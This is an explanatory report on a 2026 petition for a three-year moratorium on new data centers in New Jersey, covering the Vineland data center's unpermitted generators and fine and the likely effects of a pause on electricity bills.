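# The petition for a three-year data center moratorium in New Jersey

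## What is the petition, and who is behind it?

In 2026 the Pinelands Alliance, a conservation nonprofit in southern New Jersey, started an online petition asking Governor Mikie Sherrill to halt the approval and construction of new large-scale data centers statewide for three years, so that the state can study their effects and write rules for them. Nearly 10,000 people have signed. The petition has no legal force, and Sherrill has shown no sign of granting it. In an interview reported in September (Kahn, 2026, *Sherrill*), she argued for leaving the choice to each town, because data centers probably suit some towns and not others.

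### The Pinelands and the Alliance

The Pinelands, or Pine Barrens, cover about a million acres of coastal plain between Philadelphia and Atlantic City. They sit above the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, a shallow body of groundwater that feeds wells, streams and wetlands across much of southern New Jersey. *The pause that saved the Pines* (Yeh, 2026) puts the aquifer's volume at about 17 trillion gallons. By the 1970s, suburbs were spreading in from the edges and there were plans for an international jetport. The state created the Pinelands Commission in 1979 to control development, and the Commission's Comprehensive Management Plan has governed land use in the region since 1980.

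The Alliance is a private group with no regulatory power, and it is easy to confuse with the Commission. The Pinelands Alliance (2018) says on its website that its purpose is to protect and explore the Pine Barrens. Jaclyn Rhoads is its executive director. Heidi Yeh, its policy director and a marine scientist by training, has done much of the public arguing for a moratorium, sometimes under the group's longer name, the Pinelands Preservation Alliance.

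The Pinelands Alliance wants a statewide pause even though its own region needs one least. The Pinelands Commission's plan already keeps data centers out of most of the Pinelands. By August 2026, according to the Alliance's *Data Centers Invading NJ Through Redevelopment Loophole* (2026), Manchester Township was the only municipality there whose zoning still allowed one. In a commentary for The Jersey Vindicator, the Alliance's policy director conceded that the Pinelands are "mostly safe" before asking about the rest of the state. But the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer extends past the Commission's boundary. Vineland, where developers have been building a very large data center, is outside the Commission's jurisdiction and draws its water from that aquifer.

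### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software, including AI models. The computers run day and night and need constant power and cooling. Brad Lanute, the Pinelands Commission's chief planner, described the main types at a March 2026 meeting, recorded in the commission's *CMP Policy & Implementation Committee Meeting* (2026). An enterprise center typically serves one company, and a colocation center serves several. The largest are hyperscale centers, which serve companies such as Google or Meta.

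Developers and regulators measure a data center's size by its power in megawatts (MW). Lanute's Pinelands Commission slides, *AI Data Center Development and the Pinelands Regulatory Context* (2026), put a conventional center at 10 to 25 MW and a hyperscale one at 100 MW or more. The Alliance and its allies estimate that 100 MW would supply roughly 80,000 households, and that a 20 MW center uses as much electricity as all the homes in Montclair, Sherrill's hometown of nearly 40,000 people. These estimates are roughly consistent, since the first implies that 20 MW would supply 16,000 households, about what one would expect in a town of that size.

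### Who approves a data center

A data center developer in New Jersey needs permissions from several offices, each of which reviews a different part of the project.

The town decides whether the land may hold a data center. Its council sets the permitted uses through zoning and can adopt a redevelopment plan, which can override the zoning in an area the town has designated for redevelopment. Its planning board then reviews each project's site plan. Vineland's board approved a data center plan in August 2024 and an amended one in July 2025. It has since approved a site plan for fuel cells and a tank of liquefied natural gas, according to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*.

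The Pinelands Commission must approve any ordinance or redevelopment plan that permits data centers in a Pinelands town before it can take effect. Developers must apply to the Commission before seeking local approvals, and the Commission checks the plans again once those are granted. It also requires anyone who wants to pump 50,000 gallons a day or more from the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer to show that no other source is viable and that the pumping would do no local or regional harm. In March 2026, nobody had applied to build a data center in the Pinelands. Commission staff said at the time that no immediate action was necessary and that the Commission had no authority to impose a moratorium.

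Two state agencies handle matters that cross town lines, but neither chooses a data center's site. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) issues air and water permits, which a data center may need for its generators and water supply. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (BPU) regulates electricity rates, so it has a large influence on how much of the cost of serving a data center other customers pay.

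Construction can also start before a project has all its permits. In June 2026, the Sierra Club's *Regulate data centers now* (2026) described the Vineland center as under construction without final air and water permits from the state Department of Environmental Protection. This complicates a call to halt "approvals", since a project can have full approval from its town and still be waiting on the state.

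### The text of the petition

The Pinelands Alliance's *Petition to the Governor of New Jersey*, which is well under a thousand words, first argues that hyperscale data centers need enormous amounts of electricity and water. It says South Jersey is especially vulnerable because so much of it sits on the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer. Heavy pumping could harm the aquifer, and so could contamination with PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that the Alliance says data centers use.

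The Alliance also argues that municipal officials approve many of these projects without the expertise or data to judge their effects on power grids, aquifers and neighboring towns. Yeh made the same complaint at the Commission's March meeting, where she asked for state and regional planning in place of municipal planning. The petition cites Vineland, where the Alliance says developers built first and assessed the environment afterwards, with no community input because of what it calls the redevelopment loophole. The Alliance explains elsewhere that New Jersey law does not require a town to notify residents within 200 feet when it adopts or amends a redevelopment plan. They receive notice later, when a developer files an application, and by then the plan already permits the use they want to oppose.

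The last argument is that the state should act now. Energy demand is rising, the grid is aging and the climate is putting pressure on water supplies, so approving several large data centers in a row could strain both. The Alliance adds that legislators in at least 11 states introduced moratorium bills in 2026. It offers Sherrill her own Executive Order No. 7, a 90-day freeze on new rules by state agencies, as a model.

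In the petition, the Alliance writes about strain on the grid but not household electricity bills, although Sherrill campaigned on energy costs and the Alliance's later letter to her opens with them. The Alliance doesn't mention AI in the petition either, though many signers do in their comments.

The Alliance sets three tasks for the pause:

- to study how much water and energy the state's large data centers need in total;
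- to develop statewide standards for siting, noise, energy sourcing and environmental protection;
- to make sure that communities have a meaningful voice before anyone approves a project.

These are reasonable things to want from a pause, but the petition doesn't assign responsibility for them. It doesn't name an agency to carry out the study, set a date for the standards, or say what should happen if the work is unfinished after three years.

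The Pinelands Alliance also doesn't explain why it chose three years. *Data Center Victories* (2026), its March 25 post, mentions the figure almost in passing, suggesting that towns might adopt a temporary moratorium of, "say, three years". Yeh's preferred precedent was somewhat quicker. By her account, the state paused major development in the Pinelands in the summer of 1978 and finished a plan in 1980. Three years would also be a large commitment for the governor, who took office in January 2026. A pause ordered in December 2026 would last until December 2029, nearly the end of her four-year term.

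The signers open by asking for a moratorium on "the approval and construction of new large-scale data centers", but close by asking for one on "new data center approvals" while the state conducts a comprehensive review. The closing request leaves out both construction and the words "large-scale". The omission of construction could matter a good deal to a developer who has approvals but has not yet broken ground.

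### Dates and signatures

The petition page has no launch date, but its text cites one of Sherrill's executive orders, and she took office on January 20. The Alliance was already asking readers to sign in a post on March 25, so the petition went online between those dates unless the Alliance has since rewritten the text. The March post describes the request as a moratorium of "at least three years", a slightly stronger demand than the one on the petition page.

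The petition had nearly 7,500 signatures in mid-May, according to the Pinelands Alliance's press release *60 Groups to Governor Sherrill* (2026). On July 19, Yeh gave the total as more than 9,000. Later copies of the petition page, saved months apart, show 9,988 signatures against a goal of 10,000, so either signing had almost stopped or the counter was no longer updating properly.

The campaign continued into the autumn. On September 2, Hayes (2026), in *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers*, mentioned the petition as part of the continuing push for a statewide halt and quoted a spokesman for Sherrill who said she had acted "instead of doing a three-year study on the issue". The Association of New Jersey Environmental Commissions (ANJEC) still asks visitors to its *AI Data Centers* page, which links to documents uploaded in October, to sign the petition.

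It is unclear whether the governor has received the signatures. The Alliance and its allies told her in May that they would deliver the petition soon, and Government Technology reported the plan at the time, but there seems to be no public report that they did.

The petition is open to "residents and supporters", so some signers may live outside New Jersey. Many of the comments are about a single project near the signer's home, in Manchester, Fair Lawn or South Brunswick, and quite a few signers want no data centers at all, even after three years. The number of signatures is decent evidence that thousands of people object to data centers, but weaker evidence that they want a three-year pause in particular.

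This petition is also easy to confuse with others. A different organizer started *Prohibit AI data centers in the Pinelands (2026)* on Change.org on March 12. It also lists the governor as a decision maker and has 3,113 signatures. On July 31, the Alliance and another group, Save Barnegat Bay, launched a separate petition against data centers in Manchester. At least one person says they signed both that petition and the appeal to Sherrill.

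### The May letter

The Alliance also leads the organized campaign. On May 14 it announced that a coalition had submitted a letter to Sherrill, dated May 13. Food & Water Watch (2026), an environmental group that signed the letter, has published it. Rhoads signed first and gave her own address as the contact for the other signatories.

News reports put the coalition at 60 groups, or more than 60 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The list has 64 names, including the Alliance. Some are large or well known, including the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, the state's League of Women Voters, The Nature Conservancy and two locals of the Communications Workers of America, a labor union. Others are small and overlap. Ken Dolsky, for example, signed for three organizations.

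The groups ask Sherrill to use her emergency powers to impose a moratorium on approving and building new data centers that would draw 20 MW or more. They want it to last until the state has regulations or legislation to protect ratepayers, keep the grid reliable and limit environmental damage. An addendum spells this out in seven conditions. Much of the rest repeats the petition, in places word for word, including the passages on Vineland and Executive Order No. 7.

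The groups also tell Sherrill that thousands of residents have signed a petition "requesting this moratorium". This is slightly inaccurate, because the petition asks for a three-year moratorium on "large-scale" data centers, while the letter uses a power threshold and sets no fixed term.

### What each request would stop

The 20 MW threshold is fairly low, well within the range that Commission staff call conventional. The projects that dominate the debate far exceed it. The coalition puts the Vineland project at 300 MW and a proposal in Kinnelon at 250 MW. The threshold would also include mid-sized centers of 30 or 40 MW, which few people would call hyperscale.

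Many ordinary data centers would fall below the moratorium's threshold. By the coalition's figures, PSE&G, the state's largest utility, served 39 data centers in 2025 with a combined peak demand of 394 MW. That averages about 10 MW each, and a new center of that size could go ahead. The coalition also writes that dozens of New Jersey data centers already use 20 MW, but 394 MW is enough for at most 19 centers of that size. Perhaps the rest buy their power from other utilities, or perhaps the coalition is counting what the buildings could draw and PSE&G what they do draw. A moratorium order would have to specify which measure applies, because a center built for 40 MW may use 15 MW in its first year.

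"Large-scale", the petition's term, has no fixed meaning. A governor could read it as hyperscale and start at 100 MW, which would leave most mid-sized projects alone, or could cover more projects by starting at 20 MW. The state's new law on electricity rates for data centers starts at 50 MW, according to *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor* (Lutz, 2026). Kahn describes a September bill that would pause centers above 10 MW for six months. ANJEC counts a building as hyperscale at 100 MW, or at a lower total if it uses enough power per square foot. The campaigners' wording also varies. In August, *Concerned Residents and Advocates Confront Sherrill, Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, from Food & Water Watch, called for a halt to "all hyperscale data centers", which on the usual definition is a much smaller group than the one in the letter Food & Water Watch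 had signed in May.

Because the threshold applies to each center separately, an owner could also avoid the pause by splitting a project into smaller ones. The coalition notes that many owners run several sites. CSquare, for example, has three New Jersey facilities that use 127.2 MW combined. But the coalition's request doesn't call for counting an owner's sites together, so two new 15 MW buildings in neighboring towns would be allowed under a pause that stopped a single 30 MW building.

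The petition's three-year pause is easy to understand and plan around, but it would expire on schedule even if the state had written no rules. The pause requested in the letter could end within months if the Legislature moved quickly, or it could last for years, since the coalition wants all seven conditions met and does not say who would judge whether they had been. I would favor neither on political grounds, but a developer deciding whether to wait would surely prefer a fixed end date.

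Neither the petition nor the letter addresses projects that are already under way. The petition's opening sentence and the letter both cover construction, so either would stop a project that has site plan approval from a town but no foundations in the ground. The petition's closing sentence, which refers to "new data center approvals", would let that project proceed. The phrase could mean approvals of new data centers or any new approval for a data center. The DEP could keep issuing outstanding permits to a half-built project like Vineland's under the first reading, but would have to withhold them under the second.

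Expansions raise the same difficulty. The Vineland developers planned their buildings in four phases over twelve years and later added three buildings for power generation. Neither the Alliance nor the coalition says whether a later phase counts as a new data center, or whether a 15 MW center that adds another 10 MW exceeds the coalition's threshold. Conversions are probably easier to classify. In Manchester, a developer with township approval for warehouses is exploring a data center instead. That change would presumably count as new under either request, though that would need to be written into an order.

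## What happened at the Vineland data center?

The petition's main example is a data center in Vineland, a city about 40 miles outside Philadelphia. DataOne is building it for Nebius, a Dutch AI infrastructure company, which will use it to supply computing power to Microsoft under a $17 billion deal. Most accounts put its size at 300 MW. *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026) gives up to 350 MW, more than double what the whole city now uses.

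The Alliance is largely right that the developers built before assessing the environmental impact. Its claim that residents had no input is too strong, since there were hearings, but they came too late to change much. The most serious problem at the site was that 62 gas generators ran without permits. That was already illegal, so Vineland is a weaker argument for a moratorium than it first appears.

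### From sand mine to data center

The Pinelands Alliance compiled a timeline of the site from city records. Companies mined sand there from the 1920s, most actively between the 1960s and the 1990s. In 2012 and 2013 the zoning board granted variances (zoning exceptions) for an arena, a waterpark and a hotel, among other things. The city council voted in 2017 to draw up a plan for a redevelopment area, and a 2020 ordinance provided for "outdoor amusement" such as a golf course and clubhouse. In 2023 the council added more land and more uses, including distilleries, cigar lounges and paintball manufacturing, but it still hadn't mentioned data centers.

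On August 8, 2024, the planning board approved an application from NEP Real Estate of Vineland NJ Urban Renewal LLC for about 2.65 million square feet of buildings. Two months later, the newly built Silica Sands Golf Club hosted an event for the local chamber of commerce. Anyone driving past that autumn would have seen a golf course and had little reason to expect anything else.

Nebius announced its New Jersey data center in March 2025, and builders started replacing the golf course around then. The Sierra Club (2026) dates the start of construction to early 2025. On July 9, 2025, the planning board approved an amended plan that named DataOne as the applicant and added three buildings for power generation, so the city was now getting a power plant as well as a data center. The Alliance mentions two modest conditions set by the board, lawn irrigation and 36 shade trees along nearby avenues.

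Residents got their first real chance to question DataOne at a town hall in a local theater on January 21, 2026, when the first phase was nearly complete. According to the Pinelands Alliance's *A Town Hall Too Late* (2026), chief executive Charles-Antoine Beyney took questions for three hours and acknowledged that the event should have been held months earlier, before construction. It was not a formal public meeting, and no vote depended on it. The Sierra Club says that later that month the city excused DataOne from paying full property taxes for five years.

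DataOne released its environmental impact statement on February 24, 2026. By then parts of the center were already running.

### The redevelopment loophole

A redevelopment plan is supposed to help a town reuse land the market has neglected, and an old sand mine is a reasonable candidate. The Alliance objects to the order of the steps. By its account of New Jersey law, a town first designates an area as in need of redevelopment or rehabilitation. The council then adopts a plan by ordinance and can later amend it to add uses, all before neighbors within 200 feet are entitled to notice. Once a developer has applied and the notices have gone out, the planning board checks the application against the plan. If the plan permits the use, officials often tell objectors they are too late.

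Most residents notice only at this stage that something is happening. By then the council has already decided that the land may hold a data center, so residents can ask for little more than extra trees or a quieter fan.

Vineland's board considered DataOne's latest power plan in August 2026. A couple of hundred people came, dozens asked the board to vote no, and nobody from the public spoke in favor. The board approved the plan 8-1 close to midnight. WHYY reported that members of the majority argued that local zoning permitted the project and that it needed no variance. John Casadia, who cast the only vote against, wanted a thorough investigation of the environmental effects first.

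The Alliance's account of Vineland doesn't identify an ordinance that permitted data centers on the site. Its timeline goes from distilleries and cigar lounges in 2023 to an approved data center in 2024. The council may have amended the plan again in between, which would be the loophole the Alliance describes. Or the board may have decided that a use already on the list was broad enough to include data centers. In that case, the complaint would be about how the board read the plan, and earlier notice of ordinances would not have fixed it.

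The 200-foot radius is also very small for a project of this size. In WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*, Beyney said that DataOne had bought most of the homes a few hundred feet from the facility. Most of the residents who have complained in the press live between half a mile (more than 2,600 feet) and four miles away. Even if the city had notified every neighbor within 200 feet before each ordinance, hardly any of these residents would have received a letter.

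### Engines, then fuel cells

In spring 2026, DataOne planned to generate 85% of its power on site with natural gas from an existing pipeline and to get the rest from Vineland Municipal Utilities and Atlantic City Electric. It wanted 32 gas engines, including five for backup, and six diesel generators for emergencies. Beyney told WHYY that pollution controls would cut emissions by 95% and that the company was "not polluting more than 200 cows".

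DataOne withdrew its air permit application for the engines in May. Its attorney, Michael Fralinger, told the planning board that the company had dropped the engines because of public outcry over emissions. *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, cites public records in which the DEP found multiple deficiencies in the application. Both could explain the withdrawal, but the DEP's objections would have been an obstacle even if nobody had complained.

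The replacement is an array of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Fuel cells release far less of the pollution that causes smog, but still a lot of carbon dioxide. Under cross-examination, Bloom vice president Marisa Blackshire confirmed a figure of about 2.19 billion pounds a year, or roughly a million metric tons. Bloom has never built anything this large on one site. Its biggest installation so far, in South Korea, is 80 MW.

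The planning board heard the fuel cell proposal on August 5, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck's summary of the case. WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing* reports that the hearing lasted six hours and ended at midnight, before any member of the public had spoken. The board took public comment at the second hearing, which ended in the 8-1 vote. The approved plan also includes a 1.5-million-gallon tank of liquefied natural gas in case the pipeline supply fails.

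Whether the fuel cells need an air permit is still in dispute. Blackshire testified that their emissions are low enough for an exemption. Casandia Bellevue, an attorney at the environmental law group Earthjustice, believes that DataOne must get both a preconstruction permit and an operating certificate from the DEP. DataOne says it has the approvals it needs.

### The stop-work orders

In August, before the board's approval, the city issued two stop-work orders to DataOne, alleging that the company had started work on the fuel cells and the gas tank without permission. City officials wrote that they had no prior approvals, plans or permits for the Bloom units. The penalty for ignoring the orders was up to $2,000 per violation per day.

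DataOne replied that the notices were "limited to equipment placement work under the approved site plan" and that the pause would not affect its schedule. Ben Raabe, a contractor, said in WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center* that large commercial projects regularly start before they have all their permits. Towns permit them in stages, so a builder may have permission to grade the land while the structural plans are still in review. He added that some early work is a "calculated risk", taken in the hope that the remaining approvals will arrive before anyone notices.

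Neighbors had been complaining about a hum for months, including a couple living less than a mile away who told Floodlight that they had complained since November 2025. Residents have brought a class action claiming that the noise will reduce their property values. A residents' lawsuit also alleges that the Cumberland County health department cited DataOne in March 2026 for breaking nighttime noise limits, but the citation does not seem to be public.

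### Sixty-two generators

While DataOne was presenting its engines and then its fuel cells to the public, it was running the site on other generators. In August 2026 Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera alongside the data center and counted at least 45 of the 62 generators running. Each is about the size of a tractor-trailer. The DEP confirmed that it had issued no permits for power generators at the site and had no applications under review.

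DEP inspectors had seen the generators on July 29, about a month before Floodlight published the drone footage that made them public, but the agency had not announced anything. It told Floodlight that it had not yet fully determined whether the site was in compliance.

The DEP also says that its inspectors did not observe any generators on their previous visit, in December 2025. This seems to conflict with a letter that DataOne later sent to the agency, which Simon (2026), in *REVEALED*, obtained. According to DataOne, the first generators arrived in July 2025, when the planning board approved the three power buildings. Sixteen started running in October, another 16 in early February, and all 62 had run by June. So at least 16 large machines should have been there in December. Perhaps the inspectors saw only part of the site or were looking for something else. A DEP spokesperson declined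 to comment.

The dates when the generators started also fit the neighbors' complaints fairly well. The couple who spoke to Floodlight began complaining the month after the first 16 generators started, and the county health department received more than 100 noise complaints from March onwards. This doesn't prove the generators caused the hum, because there was also a lot of construction at the time.

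The generators burn natural gas. *New Jersey Fines Vineland Data Center $1.07 Million for Air Pollution Violations* (2026), which is based on the governor's announcement, describes 62 large natural-gas generators, and Floodlight and WHYY agree. *NJ LCV Statement on Sherrill Administration Enforcement Action Against Vineland Data Center* (2026), from the environmental campaign group New Jersey LCV, mistakenly calls them "diesel generators", probably because DataOne's old plan included six diesel generators for emergencies.

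### The fine

The DEP announced a $1.07 million fine against DataOne on September 22, 2026. In the heading of its news release (26/P44), as reprinted by Targeted News Service, the DEP accused DataOne of "building and operating 62 power generators without DEP permits". The DEP's commissioner, Ed Potosnak, called the fine by far the largest enforcement action ever taken against a data center in New Jersey.

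The legal basis for the fine is the state's Air Pollution Control Act. Anyone installing a generator of 37 kilowatts or more needs a preconstruction permit and a valid operating certificate, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026) puts the combined capacity of DataOne's 62 generators at nearly 123 MW, or about 2 MW each, which is more than fifty times the threshold.

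DataOne had argued that the generators did not need permits. After the fine, it said it disagreed with the "temporary generator determination" but would apply for the permits, and that it was moving to fuel cells. It can request an administrative hearing but has not said whether it will. Microsoft said it expects its suppliers to meet their legal obligations and was working with DataOne on the move to permanent power.

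The DEP did not shut the generators down. Simon (2026), in *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*, reports that the company has 45 days to obtain permits or stop operating, and may run the generators in the meantime. McCue (2026), in *NJDEP Issues $1.07M Fine on Data Center*, describes the 45 days as a deadline only for applying. The difference matters because an agency can take months to decide on an application.

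New Jersey classifies a site as a major source of air pollution if it could emit more than 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Simon sent technical data on the generators to Xiaomeng Jin, an environmental scientist at Rutgers, and Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Both concluded that the generators could emit more than 1,500 tons a year at full use. A major source permit requires extensive environmental review, the best available pollution controls and a public comment period, all before construction begins. This process seems hard to complete properly in 45 days.

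The generators emitted much less than 1,500 tons in practice. DataOne told the DEP that the generators had run for more than 46,000 hours in total by the July inspection, which is between 8% and 9% of the hours that 62 machines would log running nonstop for a year. Jin's best estimate of actual emissions, about 140 tons, is roughly consistent with that share and is still more than five times the major source threshold.

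Local campaigners thought the fine was too small. Matt Williams of Sustain SJ, a residents' group that opposes the project, said that $1 million does not affect companies like DataOne, and the figures support him. The fine comes to about $23 for each hour that a generator ran, or a little over one cent per kilowatt-hour if the generators were at full output the whole time. A company trying to deliver computing power under a $17 billion deal might well pay that to start early. Lower output would raise the cost per kilowatt-hour, though probably not enough to change the decision. Buckheit, who had said in August that the company should stop the generators immediately, suspected that it was "breathing a sigh of relief".

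The 45 days, counted from September 22, ended on November 6. No news outlet appears to have reported whether DataOne had its permits by then, whether it contested the fine, or whether the generators are still running.

### Was the petition right about Vineland?

Construction of the Vineland data center began in early 2025. DataOne published its environmental impact statement about a year later, when the first phase was close to finished. An impact statement normally compares a project with its alternatives, including building nothing, and there is little point in making that comparison for a building that already exists.

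The statement is the main published assessment of the project, but its account of water use also went out of date within months. In it, DataOne claimed that the project would be a "net generator of water" because the company planned to use waste heat from its engines to recover moisture. DataOne has since dropped the engines in favor of fuel cells, and the new plan needs about 8 million gallons a year from the city's supply.

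The claim that there was "no community input" is harder to defend. The planning board voted on the project in August 2024 and again in July 2025, and the Alliance refers to public meetings where officials could have raised the project's effects. By the Alliance's description of the law, neighbors within 200 feet should have received notice of a specific application. The Alliance reviewed the records and found no questions from council or planning board members about how the center would affect the community. That is a serious criticism of the officials, but it doesn't mean that the law shut residents out. The Alliance admits that it hadn't noticed the project either until a few months before the town hall.

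DataOne gave up a $6 million equipment loan agreement after a public outcry, and its attorney says it dropped the engines for the same reason. Residents could influence how DataOne would build and run the center, but by 2026 they had no realistic way to stop it. The petition's claim would be fairer if it said that the city had made the important decisions before most residents knew there were decisions to make.

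### What a moratorium would have stopped

Sherrill could not have prevented the Vineland project with a moratorium, because she took office the day before the town hall. A pause in force by the summer of 2024 would have prevented the project, along with its generators, hum and late impact statement, assuming it applied to planning approvals. By 2026, a pause could at most have frozen whatever was unfinished.

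A moratorium that applied to later phases might have made things worse for a while. The main approval left for it to block in 2026 was for the fuel cells, DataOne's replacement for the generators, so it would have kept the cleaner equipment out while the dirtier equipment was already running. Supporters could answer that the DEP would then have had to close the generators and leave the center idle, which many residents would have been happy with. That answer seems optimistic, because the DEP let DataOne continue for 45 days even after finding the generators illegal.

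Running the generators without permits, as the DEP found, broke existing rules. So did starting on the fuel cells without city approval, if the city's allegation is correct, and the nighttime noise, if the lawsuit is right about the citation. A moratorium would not have made any of this more illegal. The problem was that no one was checking for violations. The air permit process would have given residents some of what the petition asks for, since a major source permit comes with an environmental review and public comment before construction, but DataOne skipped the process and no regulator noticed for about nine months. Ben Dziobek of Climate Revolution Action Network, another group opposing data centers, has asked the governor's office to actively monitor Vineland and other construction sites, which it could do with or without a moratorium.

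By the Alliance's account, the late notice to neighbors was legal. It was apparently also legal for one city board to approve millions of square feet of data centers, and then a power plant, before the developer had published an environmental impact statement. Better enforcement would therefore not solve these problems. The Legislature would have to change the rules on redevelopment plans, for example by requiring notice when a council adds a use and requiring that it reach people much further than 200 feet away.

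The Legislature could also do this without a moratorium. The argument for a pause is that other towns might approve projects in the same way while lawmakers deliberate. That worry is reasonable, because Monroe Township added data centers to a redevelopment plan in March 2025 and reversed itself only after residents objected. But if the three-year moratorium ended with the redevelopment law unchanged, the next developer could take the same route DataOne's predecessor took in 2024.

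## Would a pause in New Jersey lower electricity bills?

A pause would probably not lower bills by much, and not before 2030. New Jersey shares its electric grid with 12 other states and Washington, D.C., and most of the data centers planned for that grid are outside New Jersey. One of the main charges through which data centers raise bills is set two or three years in advance by PJM Interconnection, the grid's operator. A pause could avoid some spending on wires inside the state, and it might do more if the regional shortage of power plants eased or if other states joined in.

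### From a forecast to a household bill

PJM has to make sure enough power plants will be available on the hottest afternoons, when demand peaks. It pays plant owners in advance for that availability, called capacity, on top of what they earn from selling electricity.

*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), which the Legislature ordered from the BPU, explains how the cost reaches customers. PJM first forecasts peak demand in each utility's zone from weather, economic growth and appliance trends. It then asks the utilities about any large additions they expect, which is how most planned data centers enter the forecast. PJM adds a reserve margin, currently 20%, to get the amount of capacity it wants to buy.

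PJM then holds an auction. Plant owners offer their capacity, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and every plant it accepts receives the same price. If the auction ends at $325, an old plant whose owner would have accepted $50 also gets $325. A small increase in demand can therefore be very expensive, because it raises the price of all the capacity, not just the last few megawatts. In the auction for 2026/27, data centers and other large additions raised the total cost by 82% while adding only 0.7% to the capacity PJM bought.

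Household electricity suppliers pay the capacity price on their customers' share of peak demand, then pass the cost on. Households that haven't chosen a supplier get one through their utility, under staggered three-year contracts. Staggering probably spreads out increases a little, but Lahvis and colleagues write that these contracts have generally not protected customers from changes in capacity costs.

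### The latest auction

PJM announced its latest auction results on July 14, 2026, for the year that starts in June 2028. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the price was $325 per megawatt per day in every zone, including those of PSE&G and JCP&L in New Jersey. That is the maximum that federal regulators currently allow. In its news release, PJM (2026) noted that the price was 2.5% lower than the year before, but only because the cap was lower. The auction still fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.

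By the May letter's estimate, 100 MW supplies about 80,000 homes, or 1.25 kilowatts each. At the $325 price, a home that used 1.25 kilowatts at the peak would pay about 41 cents a day for capacity, or $12 a month. At the 2024/25 price in New Jersey's zones, $53.31, it would have paid $2 a month. A house running central air conditioning on a hot afternoon might use 3 kilowatts, and its monthly charge would have risen from about $5 to $30. These figures are approximate because PJM also adjusts the quantities for reserves and plant reliability.

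PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of this comes from data centers by rerunning each auction without them. For the July auction, it estimated that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total, or 38%, as Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. That would be about $5 a month for the first household and $11 for the second.

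| Year starting in June | Capacity price, PJM-wide (per MW per day) | Total cost | Cost due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The data center costs for 2025 and 2026 can be calculated from percentages that Lahvis and colleagues give. These costs plus the $6.5 billion for 2027 match the three-year total of $23.1 billion in Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026).

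The apparent effect of data centers shrinks each year in the last column mostly because of the cap. Large additions raised the cost of the 2027/28 auction by 66%, but would have raised it by 283% without the cap.

Some utilities elsewhere in PJM own power plants or have long-term contracts, which partly shield their customers from these prices. But New Jersey's suppliers have bought nearly all their capacity through the auctions. The state accounts for 10% to 12% of PJM's peak demand, so its homes and businesses would pay roughly $630 million to $760 million of the $6.3 billion.

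Nearly all of this cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for unbuilt centers that could open in time. Over three auctions, forecast growth accounted for $21.3 billion of Bloomberg's $23.1 billion. The best cost argument for a pause is that customers start paying for a data center when it enters the forecast, which may be years before construction begins, so in principle they could start saving as soon as it leaves the forecast.

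### Old wires and new ones

Besides capacity, customers' bills cover the electricity itself, the high-voltage lines that carry it across the region, and the local poles, cables and substations. Capacity made up 15.8% of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2025, up from 6.5% in 2024.

Rutgers University researchers found that an average household pays $122 a month more in total utility costs than in 2020, according to *NJ Assembly Approves Bill to Protect Utility Customers*, an article on the local lifestyle site The Local Girl. They considered data centers a significant part of the increase but the aging grid a bigger one. This summary is secondhand, and "total utility costs" may well include gas or water. The researchers also acknowledge that there is little household-level evidence on data centers, and they plan to pay 200 households in New Jersey and Virginia to share their bills.

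The auction figures are at least consistent with that conclusion. In the example above, the capacity charge rose by between $10 and $25 a month. That is at most about a fifth of $122, and data centers caused only part of the increase.

But the two causes are hard to separate. When a utility replaces a 50-year-old substation, it may build a larger one because a data center has asked for service nearby. PJM also uses its demand forecasts to plan transmission lines, so an inflated forecast can lead to unnecessary lines as well as unnecessary capacity. Disputes over who should pay have already begun. *PJM capacity auction results compound 'alarm bells'* (Howland, 2026) reports that federal regulators advanced a complaint in July about cost recovery for a New Jersey power line.

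A pause would affect the cost of local wires more directly than it would affect the capacity price. If nobody builds a data center in a town, the utility doesn't have to reinforce the lines there to serve one. The savings for households may still be small, because a law that Sherrill signed in July requires large data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need. Utilities will also have to replace aging wires with or without a pause.

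### How much demand is New Jersey adding?

In the May letter, Food & Water Watch and the other groups give two different PSE&G forecasts of data center demand. In one, demand grows by 3,067 MW, from 394 MW in 2025 to 3,461 MW by 2031. In the other, which the coalition uses to estimate greenhouse gas emissions, it grows by 2,299 MW over five years, from 785 MW to 3,084 MW. The coalition links both forecasts to the same PSE&G document and doesn't explain the difference.

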